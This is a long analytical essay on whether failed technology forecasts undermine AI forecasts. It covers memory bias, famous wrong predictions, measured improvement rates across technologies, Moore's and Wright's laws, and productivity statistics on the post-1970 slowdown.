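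The researchers then asked the commuters how they would feel if they missed a train that day. Those who had recalled "any" occasion predicted they would feel terrible, while those who had deliberately recalled their worst occasion made milder predictions. Sports fans who remembered their team's victories showed the same pattern. People seem able to correct for an unusual example if they know it is unusual.

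Someone who offers the jet pack as a typical technology forecast may be mistaking a memorable example for a typical one. PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* recommends recalling several past events instead of one, so that they average out. This would help less with technology forecasts if the other examples that came to mind were also memorable failures, such as the flying car and the Moon base.

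None of these experiments tested how people remember technology forecasts. They show that people give too much weight to examples that come to mind easily, but not whether failed forecasts come to mind more easily than successful ones. Failed forecasts plausibly do, since a missing jet pack is more striking than a working satellite. But *Taking apart the roads ahead*, the paper on information technology forecasts, claims that people forget the bad forecasts. Both could be true of different people, depending on what they already believe about technology.

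### Mistaken predictions of impossibility

People who expect rapid progress also have favourite stories about failed predictions, in which an eminent person said something was impossible just before somebody did it. Some of these stories are better evidence than others.

In October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on launch. Two days later, The New York Times mocked him in an editorial. The editorial, quoted by IFLScience, guessed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years of evolution to fly easily, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might take one million to ten million years to build a working machine. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

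The Times editorial was more of a joke at Langley's expense than a considered forecast. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes that his machine was a fiasco. Not all of the press agreed with the Times. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article about the same attempt, called the hostile newspaper coverage regrettable and praised him for trying.

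Simon Newcomb, a distinguished astronomer, is a better example because he had a serious argument. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reports his claim that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. The Wrights built their aeroplane from wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all known to Newcomb. *They Wouldn't Believe* cites an article he published on 22 October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights' first flight, and partly attributes the disbelief that met news of the flight to such arguments.

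In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* prints the remark without a source. If Wright remembered correctly, one of the best-informed people in the world expected flight to take fifty years when it took two. But he told this self-deprecating story after he had become famous, and he had made the prediction privately, so nobody can check how seriously he meant it.

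The physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark about atomic energy became broader as people repeated it. On 11 September 1933, he spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about experiments that split atoms by firing protons at them. According to the next day's Times of London report, which *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, he said that these processes were a very inefficient way of producing energy, and that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine".

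*Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable from London that the Otago Daily Times printed two days after the talk, left out the method's inefficiency. Its headline was "A theory exploded", and it said experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report later that week, also reduced the warning to a single sentence.

Rutherford was right that firing protons at atoms would not produce useful power, but wrong if he meant that no other method would. The physicist Leo Szilard read the Times report on the day it appeared and, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, thought of a workable method that afternoon, a chain reaction driven by neutrons. It worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. *Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford had foreseen something of the kind and played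 down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon, in which case his famous prediction was not sincere.

These stories show that well-informed people can badly underestimate what is about to happen, but not how often they do, because people remember these predictions for being wrong. Few people quote the engineers who correctly doubted that families would drive nuclear-powered cars. In October 2024, the financial news site investingLive used the 1903 editorial to argue that people were underestimating AI. It made the mistake of generalizing from a prediction remembered for being wrong, as do people who cite jet packs to argue the reverse.

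Muehlhauser wrote in *Futurism's Track Record* that he had looked up many old predictions and had the impression that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically possible. He thought futurists were far more accurate about what was possible but often expected it too soon. A reader replied that, according to Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, most predictions were wrong and too much optimism was the more common error. The two views are compatible if the futurists who published predictions were more optimistic than the educated people around them. Muehlhauser wrote that he would like to see a systematic survey.

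### Remembering only the successes

Technology enthusiasts often cite Arthur C. Clarke's prediction of communications satellites. In 1945 he proposed placing relay stations in an orbit where they would stay above the same point on the Earth, and satellites in that orbit now carry television and telephone calls. People rarely mention that he imagined the stations would have living quarters for a crew and regular supply rockets, or that he expected robot explorers on Mars.

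People also often cite Moore's law as a reason to trust exponential curves. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next ten years. In 1975 he slowed the rate to a doubling every two years, which is the version people usually quote. It was still a remarkably good forecast. American utilities were also extending a steady trend when they overestimated future electricity use and ordered too many reactors, but people rarely mention that forecast when they discuss whether to trust exponential curves.

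Futurists can become famous through luck. Suppose that 1,000 people each make three unrelated predictions, and each prediction has a 10% chance of coming true. On average, one person will get all three right by chance. Journalists will call that person a visionary, but their next prediction still has only a 10% chance of coming true. Real forecasters differ in skill, so three surprising successes are some evidence of skill, but people who never hear about the other 999 forecasters will overestimate how strong that evidence is.

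Successes are even easier to find in fiction. Another commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* pointed out that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" described networked home computers and something like a search engine. Someone else replied that magazines had published so much science fiction, of so many kinds, that a reader could find a plausible match for almost any invention.

In the example of 100 forecasts, an enthusiast who recalls 50% of the hits and only 5% of the misses remembers 22.5 hits and 2.75 misses, so about 89% of the forecasts this person remembers are hits. The same record can therefore leave one person thinking that forecasters are nearly always wrong and another that they are nearly always right.

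### What the correction changes

A sceptic who accepted the remembered failure rate of 92% would give a new technology forecast about an 8% chance of coming true, while an enthusiast who remembered mostly successes would give it 89%. Albright's audit suggests starting at 45%, before adjusting for how difficult the prediction is and how soon it is due. A forecast with a 45% chance is still more likely to fail than succeed, but the audit removes most of the case for dismissing AI forecasts because predictions of flying cars failed.

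The correction matters much less for the stagnation and saturation forms of the argument, because airliners did stop getting faster, regardless of what people remember about the forecasts. But memory affects which technologies people treat as typical. Someone who judges the pace of progress by what excited 1960s magazine writers will look mostly at transport, while someone who grew up with Moore's law will look mostly at chips. To find out how typical transport and chips are, researchers have to measure many technologies, including dull ones that nobody made promises about.

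## Measured rates of improvement in different technologies

Researchers have measured how quickly dozens of technologies improve, including those used to produce milk, beer and polystyrene. Some technologies' costs halve every year or two, others' take decades to halve, and a few have risen.

### What an annual rate means

How fast a technology appears to improve can depend on what is measured. The measure might be speed for an aeroplane, energy stored per kilogram for a battery, or calculations per dollar for a chip. Today's airliners fly hardly any faster than a Boeing 707 of 1958, but they burn far less fuel per passenger.

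Comparisons across many technologies usually rely on inflation-adjusted cost per unit, because it applies to products as different as milk and transistors. The measure is crude because it misses differences in quality. A new television is much better than an old one that cost the same, and a power station may cost more partly because it is cleaner and safer.

Progress can also be measured by the best result so far. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, a 2026 paper, does this for nine datasets on subjects including superconductors, AI and Formula 1 racing. In the competitions it covers, poor attempts are still common at late stages, so a new record doesn't mean the typical attempt has improved as much.

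Small differences in annual rates become very large over a few decades, because each year's improvement builds on the last.

| Improvement per year | Time to double | Total after 10 years | Total after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times | 180 times |
| 36% | 2.3 years | 22 times | 10,000 times |

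For *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies. The next table shows some of their results, converted into ordinary percentages.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
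| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | None: it rose | |

Technologies that do the same job can improve at very different rates. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and the first practical solar panels went into space on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. Coal, which was in use long before either, cost about the same as in 1890.

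### Estimates for nearly every technology

Few technologies have long records of cost or performance. In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee of MIT tried to estimate from patents how fast the others improve. They sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains, each covering inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge.

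Earlier work had directly measured rates of improvement in 30 domains and compared them with features of each domain's patents. The best predictor was how central a domain's patents were in the patent citation network. Technologies that build on widely used inventions tend to improve faster, possibly because they benefit from advances in other fields. Singh, Triulzi and Magee used this relationship to predict a rate for every domain.

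The predicted rates of improvement range from 2% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216%, for a type of software that exchanges information over several channels. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, more than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. Most of the domains that improve faster than computer chips are based on software and algorithms.

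Robotics improves by 18.5% a year, close to the average of 19%, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021). MIT News reported that combustion engines and batteries were among the slower technologies to improve in an earlier MIT study of 28 technologies, while optical and wireless communications were among the fastest.

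The highest predictions deserve little trust. Singh says that hardly anyone has measured the performance of software over long periods, so there is almost no data to check these predictions against. The directly measured rates ranged from 3% to 65% a year, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016). A technology that improved by 216% a year would become about 100,000 times better in a decade. The ranking of domains is probably more reliable than the exact rates, and the blog Supply Side Liberal suggests testing the method by measuring a random sample of domains.

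Each domain also counts equally, whether it covers hair removal or car engines, so the share of domains that are slow is not a share of the economy.

### How well past trends predict future ones

A measured rate of improvement helps a forecaster only if it continues. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted a formula to the data available by a past year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, a method statisticians call hindcasting.

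Two of the six formulas they compared are well known. The general form of Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−m × years)

Wright: cost = B × (total units ever made)^(−w)

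Here B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than Moore's. The formulas are equivalent when production grows exponentially, and it had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, found that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too.

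Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially. If costs fall because companies learn from making more units, a collapse in investment would slow progress, whereas Moore's law implies that progress would continue anyway. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of production during the Second World War, which found that stimulating demand lowered prices. But the study also found that Wright's law and a simple exponential trend predicted costs about equally well.

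The error formula that Nagy and colleagues fitted implies that a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty. A technology that improves by 3% a year becomes only 1.8 times better in twenty years, so the error is larger than the total improvement. If a technology improves by 36% a year, it becomes nearly 500 times better in the same period, and a threefold error matters much less.

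Farmer and Lafond improved on this method by treating cost as a random walk with drift:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + average yearly change + random shock

The average yearly change is the drift. If a shortage of materials raises the price of solar panels one year, this model expects the next year's improvement to start from the higher price. Nagy and colleagues had assumed that the price would return to its old trend line. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look:

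average squared error is proportional to h + h²/m

In this formula, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The h term comes from accumulated shocks, and the h²/m term comes from errors in estimating the drift. With five past changes, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is about nine times as large for a twenty-year forecast as for a one-year forecast. Using thirty past changes instead of five would reduce the twenty-year error by about 40%.

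Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as they do in the formula, but were larger at every horizon than it predicts, because a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. After adjusting for this, they could estimate the uncertainty of new forecasts. They gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

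They also found that technologies that improve faster do so less steadily. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Few of the records are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead, but the result gives some support to the saturation form of the argument from unmet promises.

These tests probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and corn, because their full records did not show clear improvement. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave out nuclear power. The database also covers only products made for long enough to leave a price record, which excludes promised inventions such as jet packs and Moon bases. The results are good evidence that established trends tend to last, but not that a promised invention will arrive.

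### Why some technologies improve faster

Engineers can shrink a transistor without making it less useful. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares a digital signal to a pile of sand that means "yes" if it is on the table and "no" if it is not. Half as much sand would convey the same answer. If engineers halve a transistor's length and width, four fit in the space of one, and smaller transistors have generally also been faster and used less power.

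Cars and aeroplanes can't be made much smaller because they have to fit the people inside. The power needed to overcome air resistance also rises with the cube of speed, so doubling a car's speed takes about eight times the power. Some technologies improve when engineers make them bigger. For example, Basnet and Magee cite a finding that doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%. However, engineers can't keep doubling the size of a furnace every two years.

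The rate of improvement depends on design as well as size. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of a product whose parts affect one another's costs. An inventor picks a part at random and changes it, which gives new random costs to that part and to every part that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of those parts falls.

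In the long run, costs in the model fall as follows:

cost is proportional to (number of attempts)^(−1/(γ × d))

Here d is the number of parts that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. If γ is 1 and each change affects only one part, the inventor needs about ten times as many attempts to cut the cost to a tenth. If each change instead affects three parts, the inventor needs about a thousand times as many, because a change that makes one part cheaper will often make another more expensive.

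When some parts of a product have more connections than others, the slowest-improving part eventually accounts for most of the cost. If there is only one such part, the product can go a long time without progress and then improve suddenly. The model probably exaggerates the difficulty, because real engineers don't choose changes at random and can redesign a product so that fewer parts depend on one another. But it explains how a product can improve slowly even when many people are working on it.

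Engineers can separate the parts of a chip more easily than those of an engine. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power can't be as modular as chips, which carry information. Connected parts have to match for power to pass between them efficiently, and one part often has to do several jobs to keep the machine small. Engineers also have to deal with side effects such as waste heat.

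Some costs also can't fall below a certain level. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has shown no long-term downward trend. Farmer and Lafond point out that power stations turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling that to two-thirds would only halve the fuel needed. At their usual rate, solar panels improve by the same factor in about seven and a half years. Safety can also limit how far costs fall. For example, an airliner needs a certain amount of structure, spare equipment and testing, however cheap its other parts become.

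Some technologies that work with physical things have also improved quickly. The price of solar panels has fallen enormously, and DNA sequencing, which is laboratory work, improved faster than transistors did. Manufacturers make solar cells in huge numbers from thin layers of material, and sequencing machines read many tiny fragments of DNA at once, so both technologies avoid some of the limits that hold back cars and power stations.

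### Moore's law and Smil's warning

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy and technology, has warned for years that rapid progress in computer chips gives people false expectations of other technologies. In *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* (2008), he recalled that promoters of nuclear power in the early 1970s had promised that the United States would have no coal-fired power stations by 2000.

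Vaclav Smil found in *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that most technologies for food, energy, materials and transport improve by 1.5% to 3% a year. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. The fuel efficiency of new American cars rose by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014, and the energy needed to make steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. The speed of travel between continents rose by 5.6% a year from 1900 to 1958, and has hardly changed since.

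These rates are much lower than the 19% average that Singh, Triulzi and Magee found. Smil chose old technologies that modern life depends on, whereas their list includes a lot of electronics and software. He also measured physical quantities such as yield and efficiency, which often have firm limits. Neither figure is the true rate for technology in general, but chips improve much faster than both, which supports Smil's main point.

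Kay reached a similar conclusion from Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts. Someone who had projected the past pace of change would have expected far more progress in transport, materials and medicines than happened, and too little only in electronics. Fisher and Severini say that Kurzweil and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used Moore's law as a template for technology as a whole, which is the mistake Smil warns against.

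Moore's law has described transistor counts well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and an Apple chip had more than 50 billion half a century later (Smil 2022, *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law*). Transistor counts thus doubled about every two years, as Moore predicted in 1975, though chipmakers needed ever more researchers to sustain that rate.

Improvement on other measures of chips has slowed. Smil (2023) reports in *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* that the performance of the best processors grew by 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, but by less than 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. He concludes that exponential growth in computing will soon end. Improvement in energy efficiency slowed less. In 2015, Jonathan Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD found that the number of calculations a chip could do per unit of energy at full load had doubled every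 2.7 years after 2000.

Smil also thinks that growth in transistor counts has slowed. He compares a 2008 chip with 1.9 billion transistors to a 2018 chip with 23.6 billion, when doubling every two years would have given about 60 billion. But the 2008 chip was well ahead of the trend. Doubling every two years from Intel's 1971 chip gives about 0.9 billion transistors in 2008 and 27 billion in 2018, so the later chip was only slightly behind. The slowdown in processor performance is better evidence for his view. That slowdown matters less for AI than for many other programs, because AI developers can divide the work among thousands of processors.

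### Where AI belongs

AI's two main technologies, software and chips, are both among the fastest-improving in these measurements. Software also doesn't have to carry passengers, which is a physical reason to compare AI with computing rather than with flying cars.

But cheaper computing doesn't make AI more capable at the same rate. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that the amount of computation used to train leading AI systems doubled every six months over a decade, which is about a million-fold increase. Doubling every two years would account for only a factor of 32. Developers got most of the rest by spending money to use more chips, run them longer and choose chips designed for the work. None of these figures measures how much better the systems became at their tasks.

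Robots are a harder case because they need motors, joints and batteries as well as software, and they must be strong enough to be useful without injuring people. Even so, at the estimated rate of 18.5% a year, robotics would improve about 160-fold in thirty years. Better software could also make existing robots more useful without changing their motors.

Laboratory work may limit how much AI can speed up science. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of thinking and writing and 20 hours of waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the thinking and writing a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 20.8 hours, which is less than five times as fast. Advanced AI, which by definition does mostly intellectual work, could still arrive even if cells grow no faster. AI research also involves waiting for experiments, but they run on computers, so faster chips or more efficient programs can shorten them.

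If chips keep getting cheaper while electricity and buildings cost the same, electricity and buildings will make up a growing share of the cost of running AI, as fuel does for a coal-fired power station. More efficient chips and programs can offset this by doing more work with the same electricity. Such gains are much harder for a power station that already turns a third of the energy in its coal into electricity.

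## Economic statistics on a general slowdown since 1970

The stagnation form of the argument is about technology as a whole, so assessing it requires a measure of the whole economy rather than a list of separate improvement rates. Economists look at how much more an economy produces each year from the same workers and equipment.

The best-known version of the argument comes from the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm, Founders Fund, wrote "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters". Twitter messages were once limited to 140 characters. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, quotes the line in *Technological stagnation* (2021), on his blog The Roots of Progress. He also quotes Thiel's longer explanation that there has been a lot of innovation "in the world of bits" but not much in the world of atoms, which includes supersonic travel and new forms of energy.

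The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had used up its easiest gains. Another economist, Robert Gordon, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, indoor plumbing, cars and antibiotics changed daily life between 1870 and 1970 more than anything has since. Those gains also can't be repeated, since a country can only go from having no electricity to having it once.

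In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, Freddie deBoer applies Gordon's history to AI and asks whether progress that has already slowed might slow further. He imagines an American who travels from 1910 to 1960 and finds that most households now have cars, refrigerators, televisions and flush toilets, and another who travels from 1960 to 2010 and finds better versions of the same things.

His newer essay, *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, uses infant deaths as an example. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970, and just under 6 today. The decline before 1970 saved far more babies, but the death rate fell by a little over 2% a year in both periods, so whether progress slowed after 1970 depends on whether one measures it by lives saved or by the percentage decline in the death rate.

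### Productivity before and after 1970

Gordon's main measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which economists calculate as a remainder. If output grows by 10 units and extra labour and capital explain 9, the remaining unit counts as a rise in productivity. That unit reflects better technology, but also better management and errors in the data.

The table combines Gordon's figures, as The Roots of Progress reports them, with official ones from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The two series cover somewhat different parts of the economy, so small differences between them mean little.

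| Period | US TFP growth per year | Series |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | Gordon |
| Each decade after 1970 | Below 1% | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | Official |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | Official |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | Official |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | Official |

If an economy's output from the same inputs grows 1.89% a year, it is about two and a half times as large after fifty years, compared with about 1.6 times at 0.9%. Growth in output per hour of work, a simpler measure, slowed from 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970 to 1.62% between 1970 and 2014. That slowdown raises the time output per hour takes to double from 25 years to 43.

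Growth has slowed unevenly since 1970. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) describes a sharp drop in 1973, two decades of growth at around 0.5% a year, a revival from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, and another slump after the financial crisis. Someone asking deBoer's question in 1990 would have been wrong to expect growth to slow further over the next ten years.

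Cowen and Southwood reviewed many other measures. American life expectancy rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century but by only 1.8 after 1950. The most original patents, which researchers identified partly by how much their wording differed from earlier patents, became less common after the 1990s. Scientists now work in larger teams and take longer to finish doctorates, and Moore's law has slowed on some measures. Cowen and Southwood concluded that there is good and wide-ranging evidence of a slowdown.

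They also found that totals look much better than rates per person. The world has far more scientists than before, and world output was growing by 3 to 4% a year, probably faster than in any earlier century. Much of that growth came from countries such as China and India adopting technology that already existed. Adopting it transformed the lives of more people than most inventions do, but it isn't evidence that inventors have kept up their pace.

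US economic growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–2016, according to figures they quote from Gordon. This large drop is easy to misuse as evidence of a slowdown since 1970, because it came more than thirty years after that slowdown is supposed to have begun. It also partly reflects a deep recession and slower workforce growth.

### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

The usual objection is that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. People pay nothing to read Wikipedia or search with Google, so gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy sells, includes little of the value of these services. If free services replace paid ones, GDP can fall while people become better off.

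The value missing from the statistics seems too small to explain the slowdown. Cowen and Southwood cite the economist Chad Syverson's estimate that slower productivity growth after 2004 had cost the United States about $2.7 trillion in output, leaving GDP some 15% lower than it would have been. Another study put the value of free internet services to Americans at about $106 billion a year, around 4% of that shortfall. The whole technology sector made up only 7.7% of the economy in 2004, so to explain the shortfall, the statistics would have to miss far more of the sector's value than they recorded. Countries with much smaller technology sectors slowed by similar amounts.

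The timing doesn't fit either, because productivity growth fell in 1973, long before anyone had a free search engine.

GDP has also always left out a great deal of value. A course of penicillin, for example, cost far less than the life it saved was worth, but GDP included only the price. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it has become worse over time, and Cowen and Southwood found no good evidence that it has. Leaving out unpaid work, such as cooking and childcare, even makes the slowdown look milder than it was. This work was worth about 37% of GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2017. As more women took paid jobs, GDP included what they produced at work but did not subtract what their households stopped producing.

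Crawford has heard only one argument that might support the idea that measurement has gotten worse, which is that economies have shifted from goods to services, and the output of services is harder to measure. This is a reasonable suspicion, but he has never seen anyone develop it fully.

TFP can also miss or lag behind improvements in technology, and this weakness matters more for AI. If a hospital buys its surgeons better equipment, the statistics may record the improvement as more capital instead of better technology. New ideas take years to spread, and Cowen and Southwood write that the gains of 2018 may come from what people learned in 2004, or even in 1983. TFP is therefore a reasonable guide to how much technology has helped the economy over several decades, but a poor guide to how fast a new technology is improving now.

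### The figures for 2024 to 2026

American productivity has grown somewhat faster in recent years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP rose by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Output per hour has grown faster, at an annualised rate of 3.6% between July and September 2026, when it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (the Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The bureau has also revised its estimates of this growth upward, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet (2026).

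The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes much discussion of a productivity revival, but any revival is modest so far. Growth of 2.2% a year in output per hour is still below the 2.82% of Gordon's fast period, and a single quarter's figure is too erratic to be strong evidence. The improvement is also uneven. According to the bureau, TFP fell in 70 of 86 American manufacturing industries in 2023.

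AI does not explain the whole improvement, because the faster period began about three years before ChatGPT came out. But weak productivity growth is not evidence that AI isn't improving. DeBoer complains in his 2026 essay that growth is stuck at about 2%, but he also accepts that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, has transformed how programmers write software. TFP growth nearly halved in 2025 while these tools were getting better, so productivity growth can slow while AI improves.

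### How much research each improvement takes

The most careful evidence on why progress might be slowing comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as roughly the number of researchers, which they estimate by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly educated workers. Research productivity is the growth per researcher. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at the same percentage rate forever.

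In the United States, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while total factor productivity growth fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. In the most famous case, chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Most of the factor of 41 comes from growth in research effort, which rose by a factor of 23. Bloom and colleagues point out that slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. The factor of 41 therefore doesn't measure the fall in progress itself, since the country still made a little over half as much progress per year as before.

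They also calculated how quickly research gets harder as a technology advances:

research productivity is proportional to (level already reached)^(−β)

A larger β means each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The table gives some estimates from the paper's 2017 version.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
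| Computer chips | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21, or never | 2.5 or below zero |
| New drugs | −3.5% | 20 | Not estimated |

The ranges for corn and cotton depend on which research counts as effort.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though chips have by far the lowest β (how steeply research productivity falls as a technology improves) of the fields where Bloom and colleagues found research getting harder. By their formula, doubling transistor density makes chip researchers only about 13% less productive, whereas doubling the TFP of the whole economy makes researchers about 90% less productive. Chip research productivity fell so far because companies kept adding researchers and density doubled more than twenty times.

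The formula can also be used to estimate roughly what happens if research effort stops growing. Chip density was rising by about 35% a year. With a fixed number of researchers, that rate would have fallen to about 21% after ten years and to half its starting value after about fourteen. That is a serious slowdown, but density would still have grown more than tenfold in the first ten years.

Bloom and colleagues therefore show that fast progress usually needs growing effort, not that progress is about to end. This is a real concern for AI because its developers have relied on rapidly increasing research and computing budgets, which cannot grow at the same rate forever. But companies could stop increasing those budgets before or after AI can do most skilled work, and a falling return per researcher doesn't show which will happen first.

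Cowen and Southwood accept the main result but think it exaggerates the decline. The statistics count many people as researchers who spend part of their time on teaching and administration. The calculation also needs decades of data, so it covers old fields better than new ones. Nobody can compare today's research on running social networks or on large language models with the 1960s, because there was none then. However, Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity across the economy as a whole, which should include new fields.

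Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection to using constant *percentage* growth as the standard. If a fixed team of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre to corn yields every year, annual growth falls from 4% when yields are 50 bushels to 1% when they are 200. The team's measured productivity therefore falls by three-quarters, even though it adds the same amount of corn each year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they could more accurately have asked in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

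One exception in their medical data is cancer research, which became considerably more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before its productivity fell. Ideas in a young field can get easier to find for a while as researchers acquire better tools and learn which questions to ask.

### Two writers who changed their minds

Scott Alexander once thought the claim of a slowdown was obviously false. In *Promising The Moon*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2014, he imagines telling a personified 1969 about the technology to come. He lists instant digital cameras, thousands of songs on a pocket device, and on-demand access to nearly every film ever made. He adds robots that vacuum and perform surgery, medical scanners, new vaccines, satellite navigation, free video calls, and an encyclopedia containing almost everything. He then says that some people in 2014 think technology has stalled,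 which he presents as harder to believe than the inventions.

In the second half of the essay, Alexander explains why the famous promises failed. He argues that futurists picture something that would look impressive and assume that fifty years of work will produce it. But hardly anyone does that work, because technology moves in small steps toward whatever is useful and profitable unless a government or a very rich person pays for something else.

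He writes that people haven't colonised space because they have little reason to. They haven't colonised Antarctica either, though it is warmer and has air, and they have little reason to while Nebraska has nine people per square kilometre. Even if school trips to Mars were routine, he would expect only a few research stations, a tourist resort and a libertarian compound there, roughly what exists in the Mojave Desert. Companies that want oil from under the sea put a rig on the surface instead of building a domed city on the seabed. Smart houses kept disappointing people because they can easily walk over and flip a light switch.

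Alexander didn't think this was always a good way for technology to develop. A Mars colony might protect humanity against a disaster on Earth, but nobody will build one by taking only profitable steps. He also thought that subsidies had gotten solar power through a stage when it was unprofitable.

A reader who signed as Salem pointed out that the long list of inventions in the first half shows that progress continued, but not whether it slowed. To show that, Alexander should have compared the 45 years after 1969 with the 45 years before. Another reader, Alyssa Vance, objected that some of his examples were too easy, because hardly anyone had seriously planned ten-mile-high buildings, whereas plenty of people had planned nuclear power for everybody.

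In November 2019, Alexander added the essay to his public list of errors, which is now on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page. He wrote that his post had been wrong "despite its confidence and snark", and that later research, which Cowen had summarised well, had found strong evidence of a slowdown.

The correction applies only to the claim that progress hadn't slowed. The argument about profit still explains well why there is no Moon base, and it fits the history of Apollo. But it can't explain the slowdown, because the progress that makes businesses more productive, which total factor productivity (TFP) measures, slowed too.

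Alexander's argument about profit also points to a difference between AI and a Moon colony. A half-built Moon colony earns nothing, and a finished one might not earn much. An AI system that can do a tenth of an accountant's work is already worth selling, and one that can do a fifth is worth more. Developers can therefore make money on the way to advanced AI, though not necessarily enough to cover their costs.

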